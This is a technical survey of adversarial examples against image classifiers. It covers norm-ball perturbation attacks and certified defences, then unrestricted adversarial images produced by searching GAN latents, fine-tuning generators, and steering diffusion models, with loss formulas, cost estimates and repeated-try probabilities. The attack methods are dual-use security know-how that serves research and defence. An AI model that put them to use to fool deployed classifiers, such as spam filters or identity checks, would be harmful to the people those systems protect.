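# Defending image classifiers against adversarial examples made by generative models

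## What makes an image adversarial when there is no original to compare it with?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9 or the name of an object. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from images that people have labelled. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has designed so that a particular classifier, called the target classifier, returns the wrong class. The class that people agree the image shows is its true label. In most research, the attacker starts with a photograph that the target classifier gets right and alters it very slightly. Since 2018, researchers have also made adversarial examples with generative models, which are networks that turn random numbers into new images. People can say what such an image shows and the target classifier gets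 it wrong, but there is no original photograph to compare it with. The best-studied defences cover only the neighbourhood of a known image, meaning the images very close to it, so this section explains that neighbourhood first.

### Small changes to a known image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a barely visible change, computed to maximise the network's prediction error. The same change could also make a different network, trained on different data, misclassify the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of these networks. A linear score adds up a contribution from every pixel, so changes too small to notice in any one pixel can together move the score a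 long way if they all push it in the same direction.

A perturbation-based adversarial example is a misclassified image within a small fixed distance ε of a correctly classified original. The images within that distance form the norm ball around the original, where a norm measures the size of the change. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance over all the pixels, and ℓ0 counts how many pixels differ. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers mostly use an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255, which means the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

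The standard attack inside the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence. It uses the loss L, the quantity that training drives down and that is high when the classifier is wrong. Starting from a random point in the ball, the attacker computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves every pixel one step of size α in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats:

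x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

θ stands for the classifier's weights, y for the true label, ∇L for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Π for the projection back into the ball. Computing the gradient requires θ, so this is a white-box attack, which needs access to the classifier's internals, unlike a black-box attack. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

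At each step of adversarial training, PGD searches the ball around each training image for the image with the highest loss, and the classifier learns to give that image the right label. The goal is to find the weights θ that minimise the average of this *maximum* loss. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used the method to reach 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, the most robust of which gets 93.6% of clean test images right and 75.28% under a standard battery of four attacks with ε = 8/255. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right. The 30 classifiers listed for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, average 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under attack, with a ball half as wide. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe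 robustness to small perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

PGD searches the ball for an adversarial image, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. In *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), Brau, Piras and colleagues point out that adversarial training only approximates the worst case in the ball, so it comes with no guarantee. A certified defence, by contrast, pairs the classifier with a proof that no change within a stated set alters its answer on a given input. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), Eric Wong and Zico Kolter consider every output the network could give for images in the ball. That set has a complicated shape, so they enclose it in a simpler, larger one. If the same class scores highest everywhere in the larger set, the classifier assigns that class to every image in the ball.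 The method raises some false alarms because the larger set also contains outputs that no image in the ball produces.

Two other routes to a certificate matter later. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a majority vote, and its guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit by construction how fast their scores can change. If no change to the input can move the scores by more than L times its own size, the gap between the top score and the runner-up gives a safe radius directly. For ℓ2 distance the radius is

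(top score − runner-up) / (L·√2)

so a network with L = 1 and a lead of 0.6 is safe out to a distance of about 0.42. That is a small distance when it has to cover all the pixels at once. Even so, in the comparison in *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper that scales such networks to billions of parameters, the best result at roughly this radius on CIFAR-10 without extra training images was 49.0% of test images both correctly classified and certified. An older and much smaller network holds it.

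Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

### Two definitions

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, set out the difference between the familiar attack and the newer one in a pair of definitions. Let f(x) be the class that the target classifier assigns to an image x. Let o(x) be the true label, which Song and colleagues attribute to an "oracle" o, in practice human judgment. The oracle gives an answer only for a set O of legitimate images, because a screen of static has no true label. Finally, let T be a set of labelled images, normally the test set. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

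A_p = { x in O : some x′ in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

and the unrestricted adversarial examples are

A_u = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

The first line describes an image x that is close to a test image x′. The classifier labels x′ correctly, and people would give x the same label, but the classifier gives x a different one. The second line omits x′ and requires only that the classifier mislabel x.

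A_u contains A_p because every x in A_p lies in O and satisfies o(x) ≠ f(x), which is all that A_u requires. A_p does not contain A_u if the classifier misclassifies even one legitimate image that is not within ε of any correctly classified test image. Such images are not hard to find. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) picked ten of their generated digits for their likeness to the MNIST training data and searched that data for the closest match. The nearest image they found still differed by 0.838 at some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Certified defences on MNIST typically cover changes of about 0.1.

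A_u is a very large set. Its definition doesn't require an attacker, so it includes even ordinary test photographs that the classifier gets wrong. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defends the older usage, in which an adversarial example is an input that somebody *designed* to cause a mistake. The broader definition also changes what complete success would mean for a defender. A classifier could in principle empty A_p by giving the same answer near each image it already gets right, but to empty A_u it would have to agree with people on every image that has a true label.

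The boundary of O is a matter of choice. Song and colleagues mean images that look realistic. Dunn and colleagues count any image with a recognisable class, realistic or not, so a crudely drawn 4 that everybody reads as a 4 still qualifies. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a public contest between attackers and defenders, accepts any image that a panel of human judges unanimously finds unambiguous, whether the attacker edited it, built it or found it. The wider definition, any image with a clear true label, is more useful for security because an attacker seldom needs a realistic image. All these definitions exclude "fooling images", patterns of noise that a classifier confidently assigns to a class although people see nothing in them, because an image with no true label cannot be misclassified.

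### What the norm ball did for researchers

When attacks had to stay within a small ball around an original image, the true label was already known. If an image differs from a photograph of a cat by an amount nobody can see, it still shows a cat, and the label in the dataset still applies. An attacker could therefore make a million adversarial examples without asking anyone what they depict. According to Rando and colleagues, researchers adopted the ball because swapping the cat for a dog is not an interesting attack, and closeness to the original served as a proxy for leaving the content unchanged.

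It also gave the defender a bounded set to protect, which for digital images is finite. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with ε = 8/255 each can take at most 17 settings, so the ball holds up to 17^3072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits. Nobody can check them one by one, but PGD can search the set and a certificate can cover all of it. Two research groups using the same ε can also compare their results. A_u provides no starting image for a search and no boundary to limit what a proof must cover.

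The norm ball was always a doubtful description of attackers. Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but produces a large change in any of the usual norms, while images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look very different from one another. They also looked for a real product or service whose attacker had to make *indistinguishable* changes, and in 2018 found no compelling case. Rando and colleagues view the ball more favorably. They consider robustness inside it necessary but not sufficient for robustness overall, because a classifier that withstands attacks there may still fail elsewhere.

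Song and colleagues use a stop sign to illustrate adversarial examples that are not perturbations of an existing image. An attacker limited to perturbations draws graffiti or puts stickers on an existing sign. A less restricted attacker replaces the sign with one made to be adversarial. The new sign may be smaller and have different lettering, as long as people still read it as a stop sign. A guarantee about the old sign, or about small changes to photographs of it, does not apply to the replacement.

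The example illustrates the idea well, but the crime is not very plausible. Gilmer and colleagues had already objected to the sticker version because knocking the sign over is easier and needs no knowledge of machine learning. That objection applies even more strongly to manufacturing a sign. Image spam, which they also discuss, is a better example. A spammer who wants to get an advertisement past a filter composes the picture from scratch, so there is no original it has to resemble. The only constraint is that people can still understand the advertisement.

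### Generators, as far as they matter here

Without a similar image in the test set, the attacker needs another way to know what an image shows. Song and colleagues use a generator, a network g that takes a vector of random numbers z, called the latent vector, and a requested class y, and returns an image g(z, y). Each new z gives a different image of that class, and small changes to z tend to alter meaningful features of the picture rather than isolated pixels. If the generator were perfect, the true label of g(z, y) would always be y, and the attacker would only have to find a z and a y for which the classifier f gives the wrong answer, f(g(z, y)) ≠ y. But a real generator asked for a 3 may draw something that people read as an 8. If the classifier also answers 8, the attack has failed even though f(g(z, y)) ≠ y, so people need to check the labels.

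The early attacks used generative adversarial networks (GANs). "Adversarial" here refers to how the model learns, not to an attack on a classifier. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. The two train together, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. GAN training is notoriously unstable, but when it succeeds, the generated images resemble the real data. Song and colleagues' attack used a variant called the auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which adds a classifier that predicts the class of each image and rewards the generator when the prediction matches the class requested. This auxiliary classifier is part of the attacker's equipment and is separate from the target classifier. Once a GAN has finished training, each image takes one pass through the generator.

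A diffusion model generates an image more slowly. *ScoreAdv* (2025) describes a process that adds noise to an image over many steps, which the model reverses by removing a little noise at a time. To make a new image, the model starts from noise alone. Each removal step requires a pass through a network, so one image takes many passes, but each step is also a chance to steer the image towards something the target classifier gets wrong. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), which applies the attack to laser-scanner data, notes that later attacks used diffusion models because they produce better images than GANs.

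### One word, several attacks

The meaning of "unrestricted" has changed since Song and colleagues defined it. The first revision came soon after, in *AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019). Song and colleagues search for each adversarial latent vector near a randomly chosen one, and *AT-GAN* makes this closeness part of the definition. Under its definition, an unrestricted adversarial example is a generator's output for a latent vector z* that lies within ε of another vector z whose image the classifier gets right. *AT-GAN* uses the term "non-constrained" for its own images, which a retrained generator produces from any latent vector.

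They then state that the perturbation-based set clearly lies inside the unrestricted set, and the unrestricted set inside the non-constrained one, but neither inclusion follows from the definitions. Their generator may be unable to produce a test photograph with a few altered pixels, and the unrestricted and non-constrained sets come from two different generators. The original definition makes a third name unnecessary, because A_u already includes any generated image with a clear true label that the classifier gets wrong, however the attacker found it. This report uses "unrestricted" in that sense from here on.

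A more widespread shift is the use of "unrestricted" for attacks that alter existing photographs. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes unrestricted attacks as manipulating colour, rotation or style, and *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) describes them as subtly modifying the content of original images. The LiDAR paper, from the same period, instead uses the term for new inputs made from scratch. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) criticise this imprecision in *SCOOTER* and offer a formal definition, one of the most careful recent ones. It requires a reference image and expressly excludes images made from scratch, like those in the paper by Song and colleagues that introduced the term.

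Edited photographs and images from scratch can both belong to A_u. They differ in what the defender can hold on to.

| Kind of image | What the attacker starts from | Where the true label comes from | What limits the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation-based | A correctly classified image | The original's label | Distance of at most ε |
| Edited photograph | A real image | The original's label, if the edit has left the subject alone | How far the subject survives the edit |
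| Generated from scratch | A latent vector or pure noise | The class requested, if the generator really drew it | What the generator can draw |

An edited photograph still has an original, even when the edit moves it far outside any norm ball around that original. A defender may try to undo the edit, or to list likely kinds of edit and train against them. Neither approach makes sense for an image generated from scratch, because there was no edit. Success against recoloured photographs is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work against generated images.

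An attacker can use the same diffusion model to generate an adversarial image from scratch or to edit a real photograph. The model can start from pure noise, or it can add some noise to the photograph and remove it in a direction that misleads the classifier. *ScoreAdv* can generate images from scratch without a reference image, but it can also edit a particular photograph by blending it in at each step when the attacker wants to use its content.

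## How do generators produce these images, and how quickly?

An ordinary GAN mostly generates images that the target classifier classifies correctly, because both networks were trained on the same kind of data. To get misclassified images, an attacker can search for latent vectors that produce them or change the generator's weights so that it produces little else. Searching takes hundreds of steps per image. Changing the weights requires an extra training run, but each image then takes only one pass through the generator. Diffusion models later produced better images, but again required a lot of computation for each one.

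### Searching a fixed generator

Song and colleagues leave the generator g as it is and adjust only its input. The attacker picks a source class, which the image should show, and a target class, which the classifier should wrongly return. The search starts from a random latent vector z⁰ and moves z in small steps to reduce the loss

L = L0 + λ1·L1 + λ2·L2

where λ1 and λ2 are weights that the attacker sets. Let p_f(y | x) be the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the target classifier f has in class y for the image x, and let p_c be the same quantity for the AC-GAN's auxiliary classifier. Then

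L0 = −log p_f(target | g(z, source))

L1 = the average over all coordinates i of max(|z_i − z_i⁰| − ε, 0)

L2 = −log p_c(source | g(z, source)).

Minimizing L0 pushes the image to fool the target classifier. L0 is about 4.6 when the classifier assigns 1% confidence to the wrong class and about 0.1 when it assigns 90%. To choose how to change z, the attacker backpropagates through the classifier and then the generator, so this is a white-box attack.

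L1 keeps z near its random start so that the generated images vary. Without this term, searches from many different starts might all end at the same image. Each coordinate can move by up to ε without penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows with the distance, so z can still go further if that lowers L0 by enough. On MNIST, Song and colleagues set ε to 0.1, while the coordinates of a random latent vector typically vary by about 1.

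L2 protects the true label by rising when the auxiliary classifier stops recognising the source class. This works only if the auxiliary and target classifiers make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They set the term's weight, λ2, to 100 for house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity faces (CelebA), but to 0 in every MNIST run. On MNIST, the search therefore relied only on the generator's reliability and closeness to z⁰ to preserve the label, and paid workers checked the results afterwards.

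A search runs for 100 to 500 steps, depending on the dataset and the classifier. If the classifier still doesn't return the target class, the attacker draws a new z⁰ and starts again. The classifier therefore assigns the target class to every image the attack produces, but the image may not show the source class. For an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, L0 uses whichever wrong class has the highest confidence.

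Song and colleagues explain why there should be a misclassified image so close to a random starting point. They treat the generator and the classifier together as one roughly linear function, and apply Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument to the coordinates of z instead of the pixels. This explains why the classifier's answer changes. To explain why the picture still shows the same thing, they point to the shapes of the two networks. A generator turns a few numbers into many pixels, and a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. For random matrices with bounded, independent entries, they prove a limit on how much a small input change can move the average output, and the limit is tighter for a map with few inputs and many outputs. A small step in z should therefore change the classifier's answer before it changes what the picture shows.

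They say they have not proved this for nonlinear networks. Trained weights also aren't independent random numbers, and a small average change in the pixels can still turn a 3 into an 8. The argument makes the attack plausible, but the evidence that it works comes from the human labels.

Song and colleagues also describe a version that adds a little noise to the generated image and adjusts the noise along with z:

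g(z, source) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

Here τ has one entry per pixel value, and tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the noise changes no pixel value by more than ε_attack. If the attacker replaces the generator with a lookup table of test photographs and keeps z fixed, the search adjusts only the noise, which makes it close to PGD, an older kind of attack.

### Retraining the generator

Earlier work had already trained networks to attack in a single pass. Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer's Adversarial Transformation Networks (2017) and AdvGAN, by Chaowei Xiao and colleagues (2018), learn to turn an existing image into an adversarial one. Song and colleagues note that AdvGAN keeps its changes within a small norm ball. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues' Adversarial Generative Nets produce patterned eyeglasses that make a face-recognition system misidentify the wearer.

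Sharif and colleagues also adapted their method to draw whole MNIST digits, which makes it the closest predecessor of the attacks here. The digits rarely fooled a classifier, especially when people had to be able to read them. According to Dunn and colleagues, 8.34% of the digits fooled a good 2017 classifier, and the figure fell to 0.83% after Sharif and colleagues kept only the digits that people could probably read.

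Dunn and colleagues start with a GAN that already draws good images and continue its training with an additional loss. Let F_c(x) be the raw score that the target classifier gives class c, and let y be the class requested from the generator. For an untargeted attack the new loss is

l_attack = F_y(x) − (the highest score of any other class)

which is positive while the classifier answers y and negative once it answers anything else. The target classifier stays fixed, and only the GAN changes. The loss takes for granted that the image really shows y, so the ordinary GAN loss, l_ordinary, has to keep the pictures realistic and in the right class.

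Adding the two losses together doesn't work. At each training step, Dunn and colleagues computed the gradient of each loss with respect to the generator's weights and measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For two random directions in a space with this many dimensions, it would rarely exceed 0.001 in magnitude. When they trained a GAN from scratch on both losses, the cosine drifted towards −1, meaning that almost every change to the weights that made the images more adversarial also made them less realistic.

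The two gradients conflicted much less when the GAN was pretrained. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images, while adversarial examples seem to lie close to nearly every point in it. It therefore makes sense to train the GAN to produce realistic images first, then look for adversarial ones among them.

They also changed how the two losses combine. In a plain sum, the generator can keep lowering the total by making an already misclassified image *more* misclassified, even if the picture suffers. Dunn and colleagues multiply the losses instead, after passing each through a function s:

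l_finetune = s(l_ordinary) · s(l_attack)

s(l) = 1 + exp(l) if l ≤ 0, and 2 + l otherwise.

Above zero, s rises in a straight line. Below zero it flattens out towards 1, so there is little to gain from improving a loss that is already good enough. Suppose l_ordinary is 3, meaning the image looks poor, and l_attack is −5, meaning the classifier is already firmly wrong. A plain sum gives the two gradients equal weight. The product gives the gradient for realism about 30 times the weight of the other one. (The published formula also has a constant that sets how confident the classifier's mistake should be, but Dunn and colleagues set it to 0.)

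Even so, the attack loss tended to dominate training. The share of misclassified images quickly rose to almost 100%, but the images became noticeably unrealistic, and an unrealistic image may no longer fit its true label. Dunn and colleagues therefore apply the combined loss only at randomly chosen steps, with a probability they call the attack rate. They usually set this rate to 0.1, so about nine in ten steps use the ordinary GAN loss alone, which lets the images regain their realism. Raising the rate produces more misclassified images but makes them less realistic.

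The MNIST attacks used a separate generator for each wrong answer being targeted, plus one for untargeted attacks, and each was tuned for 45,000 steps. Some images still missed the requested wrong answer and were discarded. For one combination, a 0 meant to be read as a 1, no image succeeded.

As a baseline, the untuned GAN was also tested against the same target, Wong and Kolter's certified classifier. It produced far fewer misclassified digits. Paid workers saw the requested digit in 66% of those, compared with 80% of the misclassified digits from the tuned generator. Part of that gap arises because an ordinary GAN has often drawn the wrong digit when a good classifier disagrees with the requested label. Tuning makes real mistakes by the classifier common enough to outnumber the bad drawings.

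The method also works on large pretrained generators. Dunn and colleagues took BigGAN, a published GAN that generates images resembling ImageNet photographs, and tuned it against ResNet-152, a standard undefended classifier. Within 40 training steps, ResNet-152 misclassified more than 99% of the generated images. Training BigGAN from scratch takes about 100,000 steps. Targeted attacks typically needed about 100 steps before the classifier assigned the chosen wrong class to even 10% of the images.

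Image quality fell badly. In the targeted runs, the Inception Score, an automatic measure of how recognisable and varied generated images are, typically dropped from 70 to 12. Dunn and colleagues liken this to going from slightly better than the best generators of mid-2018 to the level of those of mid-2017, and they suspect that longer tuning would recover some of the loss. The score may exaggerate the damage, because it relies on another image classifier, which the attack may also have fooled. The 99% is the share of images on which the classifier disagreed with the requested class. Nobody asked people what the ImageNet pictures showed, so some of them may not have clearly shown that class, or any class. The 80% on MNIST is much better evidence, even though the task is far simpler.

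### Training a copy against the original

*AT-GAN* also changes the generator's weights, but it uses a different method to keep the images realistic. Wang and colleagues train a GAN in the usual way and make a copy of its generator. The original stays fixed, and the copy trains against the target classifier with the loss

L = α·L_a + β·L_d

L_a is the classifier's prediction error measured against the wrong class that the attacker wants, so it falls as the classifier becomes more confident in that class. L_d is the distance between the copy's image and the original generator's image for the *same* latent vector and class:

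L_d = ‖G_original(z, y) + ρ − G_attack(z, y)‖

where ρ is a small amount of random noise. The GAN's discriminator has no part in this second stage. If the original draws a decent 3 for some z, the copy has to draw something near that 3 which the classifier misreads. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 1.

They support the design with a theorem showing that as the largest allowed distance between paired images shrinks to zero, the copy's distribution of images approaches the original's, which should match the real data. The theorem doesn't help much, because in the limit the copy produces exactly the same images as the original, and the classifier gets most of those right. The proof also relies on a faulty inference, that if paired images are close together, the two generators must be about equally likely to produce any given image. Two images can be nearly identical even when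 one generator can produce only the first and the other only the second.

Dunn and colleagues, who developed their attack independently, object to the distance penalty. They argue that it stops the generator from producing unrestricted examples without guaranteeing that an image lies within a norm ball of a realistic one. Their method uses the ordinary GAN loss, which allows any realistic image of the right class and so gives the generator more ways to get around a particular defence.

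The objection is right about the attacker's freedom, but it doesn't rule the images out, because Song and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on which loss produced an image. The penalty also constrains the copy only loosely. Wang and colleagues show pairs of digits in which the copy's version has visibly changed shape. This makes another of Dunn and colleagues' complaints more serious, which is that Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the classifier disagreed with the requested class, without asking people to label the images. Dunn and colleagues think it unlikely that every image kept its label, and in their own experiment about a fifth did not.

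### Steering a diffusion model

At each denoising step, a diffusion model estimates the noise in an image x_t and removes some of it to give a slightly cleaner image x_(t−1). An attacker who uses a classifier's gradient must choose which image to compute it on and where to add it.

*ScoreAdv* adds it after every step and needs no training, because it uses a published diffusion model as it is. The model first takes an ordinary step towards the class y that the image should show. To do this it runs the network twice, once with the class and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. The attack then shifts the result x̄ slightly towards the wrong class:

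x̃ = x̄ + s_a · σ_t² · ∇ log p_f(target | x̄)

The constant s_a sets the strength of the push, and σ_t is the amount of random noise at that step, so the pushes become smaller as the image becomes clearer. The next denoising step removes whatever looks like noise, which tends to remove crude adversarial patterns and keep those that fit the picture. When the image is finished, *ScoreAdv* computes the classifier's gradient again, adds it to the starting noise, and repeats the whole process. The standard setting is three rounds of 1,000 steps.

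The gradient in this formula comes from a classifier that was trained on clean images but is applied here to a half-finished, noisy one. *ScoreAdv* addresses this problem only in its face recognition version, which first predicts the clean image and then computes the gradient on that prediction. It also counts a generated image as a success whenever the classifier returns the target class, whether or not people would see the true class, y. On ImageNet, 97.6% of its images met that test against a ResNet-50 classifier to which the attack had full access.

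Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, start from a written description and focus on the quality of the gradient. One option is to run the denoising process to the end and compute the gradient back through all of it. This takes a lot of computation, and the search may succeed by fooling the *diffusion model*, so that the picture no longer matches the description. Another option, which takes less computation, is to compute the gradient on one image and apply it to a noisier version. But the best direction changes from step to step, so a pattern that works early may have no effect by the end.

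Their method takes a middle course. At each of the later denoising steps, it jumps from the current noisy image to a rough prediction of the finished one, using between one and four large steps. It shows this sketch to a classifier, computes the gradient back through those few steps, and adjusts the noisy image before normal denoising continues:

x_(t−ΔT) = f(the x_t that maximises L_attack(M(G(x_t))))

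In this formula, f is one ordinary denoising step, G is the quick jump to a sketch of the final image, and M is the classifier. The attack is black-box, so the gradient comes from a stand-in classifier. The adjustments at a given step stop once the estimated chance of failure falls below 10%, or below 1% on the method's first attempt, so an easy image needs fewer adjustments than a hard one.

Hu and colleagues keep the picture true to the description by also having the model finish an ordinary image from the same intermediate point and limiting how far the adversarial image can differ from it. *AT-GAN* uses nearly the same method. Dunn and colleagues' objection applies here too, because although the attack starts from noise, it creates its own original image and has to stay close to it.

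An attacker who wants to use the whole denoising process soon runs out of memory. Computing a gradient through 50 steps normally requires storing the intermediate results of all 50, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *IDATA* that this forces most such attacks to use only the last few steps, although using more steps generally makes them stronger. Their attack edits a photograph rather than making an image from scratch. It converts the photograph to a compressed code, adds noise up to a chosen step, changes the code slightly, and denoises it back into a picture. Over repeated rounds, the attack improves that change using the gradient of the classifier's loss, computed back through the full chain.

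Pan and colleagues save memory by making every denoising step exactly reversible. They process two copies of the code and update each using the other, so the computer can work out any earlier state from the later one instead of storing it. The memory needed for these intermediate states then stays the same however many steps the chain has. The method takes more computation, because each step runs the diffusion network twice, once per copy, and the computer has to recalculate the earlier states as it works back through the chain. They also change only the low-frequency part of the code, which holds broad shapes rather than fine texture, because other classifiers are more likely to respond to the same broad shapes.

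### What an image costs

| Attack | Before the first image | For each image | Time for 1,000 MNIST images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent search, Song and colleagues | Train a GAN | 100 to 500 steps, forwards and backwards through generator and classifier | At least 2.5 minutes |
| Fine-tuned generator, Dunn and colleagues | Train or download a GAN, then tune it | One generator pass | Not measured |
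| *AT-GAN*, Wang and colleagues | Train a GAN, then tune a copy | One generator pass | 0.2 seconds |
| PGD | Collect labelled images | 20 steps, forwards and backwards through the classifier | 1.8 seconds |
| *ScoreAdv* | Download a diffusion model | Up to 6,000 runs of the diffusion network, plus classifier gradients | Not applicable |
| Text-guided diffusion, Hu and colleagues | Download a diffusion model | Normal denoising, plus gradients through one to four large steps at each later step | Not applicable |
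| *IDATA*, Pan and colleagues | Download a diffusion model and choose a photograph | Repeated gradients through the denoising chain | Not applicable |

The MNIST times come from Wang and colleagues, who ran the attacks against the same classifier on one graphics card. *AT-GAN* was at least 750 times as fast as latent search, the earlier way of getting unrestricted examples, but only nine times as fast as PGD, a perturbation attack. The simplest perturbation attack, which takes a single gradient step, needed 0.3 seconds for 1,000 images, hardly longer than *AT-GAN*. Once trained, a generator also no longer needs the target classifier, while PGD and latent search need the classifier's gradient for every image.

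Dunn and colleagues claim that a tuned generator is 400 to 2,000 times faster than latent search. They calculated this by counting passes through the networks. Each search step takes four passes, one forwards and one backwards through each of the generator and the classifier, so a search of 100 to 500 steps takes 400 to 2,000 passes, while a tuned generator needs one. They count all passes equally, although a backward pass usually takes longer than a forward one and the two networks differ in size. They also leave out failed searches that have to start again. Still, the estimate agrees well with measured times. Wang and colleagues ran latent search with 200 steps, for which the same method gives a factor of 800, and they measured at least 750.

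Neither figure includes the time spent on tuning, which neither paper reports. Whether tuning is worthwhile depends on how many images the attacker wants. The attacker breaks even after

N = tuning time / (search time per image − generation time per image)

images. Latent search took at least 0.15 seconds an image, and *AT-GAN* took 0.0002 seconds, which is small enough to ignore. Suppose tuning takes an hour, or 3,600 seconds. Then N = 3,600 / 0.15 = 24,000. An attacker who wants a hundred images should search for them, and one who wants a million should tune a generator. If tuning takes only a minute, the break-even point falls to 400 images.

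The hour is an assumption, but Dunn and colleagues' settings allow a rough check without it. Their MNIST tuning ran for 45,000 steps of 100 images each, or 4.5 million images. If each image went forwards and backwards through both the generator and the discriminator, tuning took at least 18 million passes. Latent search takes 400 to 2,000 passes per image, so the break-even point would be between 9,000 and 45,000 images. It is probably higher, because the count leaves out the discriminator's own training and the passes through the target classifier.

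A tuned generator saves much less time over PGD, which took 0.0018 seconds an image. The saving is only 0.0016 seconds an image, so the generator would have to make 2.25 million images to make up for an hour of tuning. That doesn't include the time it took to train the original GAN, which PGD doesn't need. Attackers would therefore tune a generator to get images that PGD can't produce, including ones that fool classifiers hardened against small perturbations, rather than to save time.

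These figures apply to one target classifier. If the defender retrains it, as Dunn and colleagues did in another experiment, the attacker may have to tune the generator again. Tuning can take a similar amount of computing time for larger images, because a BigGAN step took about 100 times as long as an MNIST step but tuning needed about 100 times fewer steps.

*ScoreAdv*, a diffusion attack, needs no tuning, but it takes 6,000 network runs to make one image (three rounds of 1,000 steps, with two runs per step), and later images take as much computation as the first. Hu and colleagues' early stopping and Pan and colleagues' reversible steps reduce the computation in parts of the process, but neither brings the total near a single pass. An attacker who needs a few convincing photographs can accept this. For very large numbers of images, the tuned GAN still takes much less computation, though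 the human label checks that support it were done on MNIST digits.

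## What does an unlimited supply change for the defender?

Some attackers need only one image that works, such as a photograph that gets past an identity check, while others, such as spammers, want many different images that all work. One working image is enough to defeat a classifier whose mistakes the attacker can find in advance. A stream of them also defeats defences that depend on an image having been seen before, and defences that stop most attempts but not all. A tuned generator can make a thousand images of digits in a fraction of a second, which mainly helps attackers who want many images.

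### Repeated tries

Suppose a defence stops 99.9% of adversarial images, so that each one has a probability p = 0.001 of getting through. If the attacker sends n images and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the probability that all n fail. For 1,000 images this comes to 63%, and for 10,000 images to 99.995%. To hold the attacker's chance to 1% over 10,000 tries, the defence could let through only one image in a million.

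An attacker who will accept any mistake doesn't need a generator against a weak classifier. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) point out in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that their own CIFAR-10 classifier gets 8% of ordinary test images wrong. The attacker can therefore expect a mistake after about 13 random images. For a classifier that gets 99.5% of clean images right, like the best one in *VanillaBench*, the figure is about 200.

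Whether the tries are independent depends on what p measures. If the attacker draws a fresh latent vector for each try, the images are independent draws from one generator, and the formula is exact as long as p is that generator's pass rate. But a defender who quotes 0.1% may have averaged over many attacks, and a single generator's pass rate can be much higher or lower than the average.

Imagine a defence that stops everything from 99 generators in 100 and lets through 10% of the images from the remaining one. The average pass rate is still 0.1%. An attacker who picks one generator at random now has only a 1% chance of success, and sending 10,000 images instead of 1,000 hardly improves it. If the attacker happens to have the lucky generator, though, about 1,000 of the 10,000 images get through. In general, if q is the pass rate of a randomly chosen generator, the probability of at least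 one success is

1 − (the average of (1 − q)^n over all generators)

which is never higher than the simple formula gives for the same average pass rate. The 63% is therefore an upper limit.

The attacker can get back to about a 63% chance of success by spreading the 10,000 images over 100 generators, if their pass rates are independent. The chance then depends on the number of generators, and each new one requires a tuning run rather than a single pass through a network. Generators tuned from the same GAN against the same classifier may also find the same weaknesses, in which case 100 of them give the attacker fewer than 100 independent tries.

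Experiments by Dunn and colleagues suggest that failures do cluster in this way. When they trained a classifier on images from Song and colleagues' attack, whose generator never changes, the attack soon stopped working, even though each training step used new images. Their own attack recovered after each round of training because they tuned its generator again against the new classifier. The share of images that fooled the classifier climbed back above 80%, though nobody checked the true labels in these rounds. One generator's pass rate can evidently fall to almost nothing while the next one's is very high.

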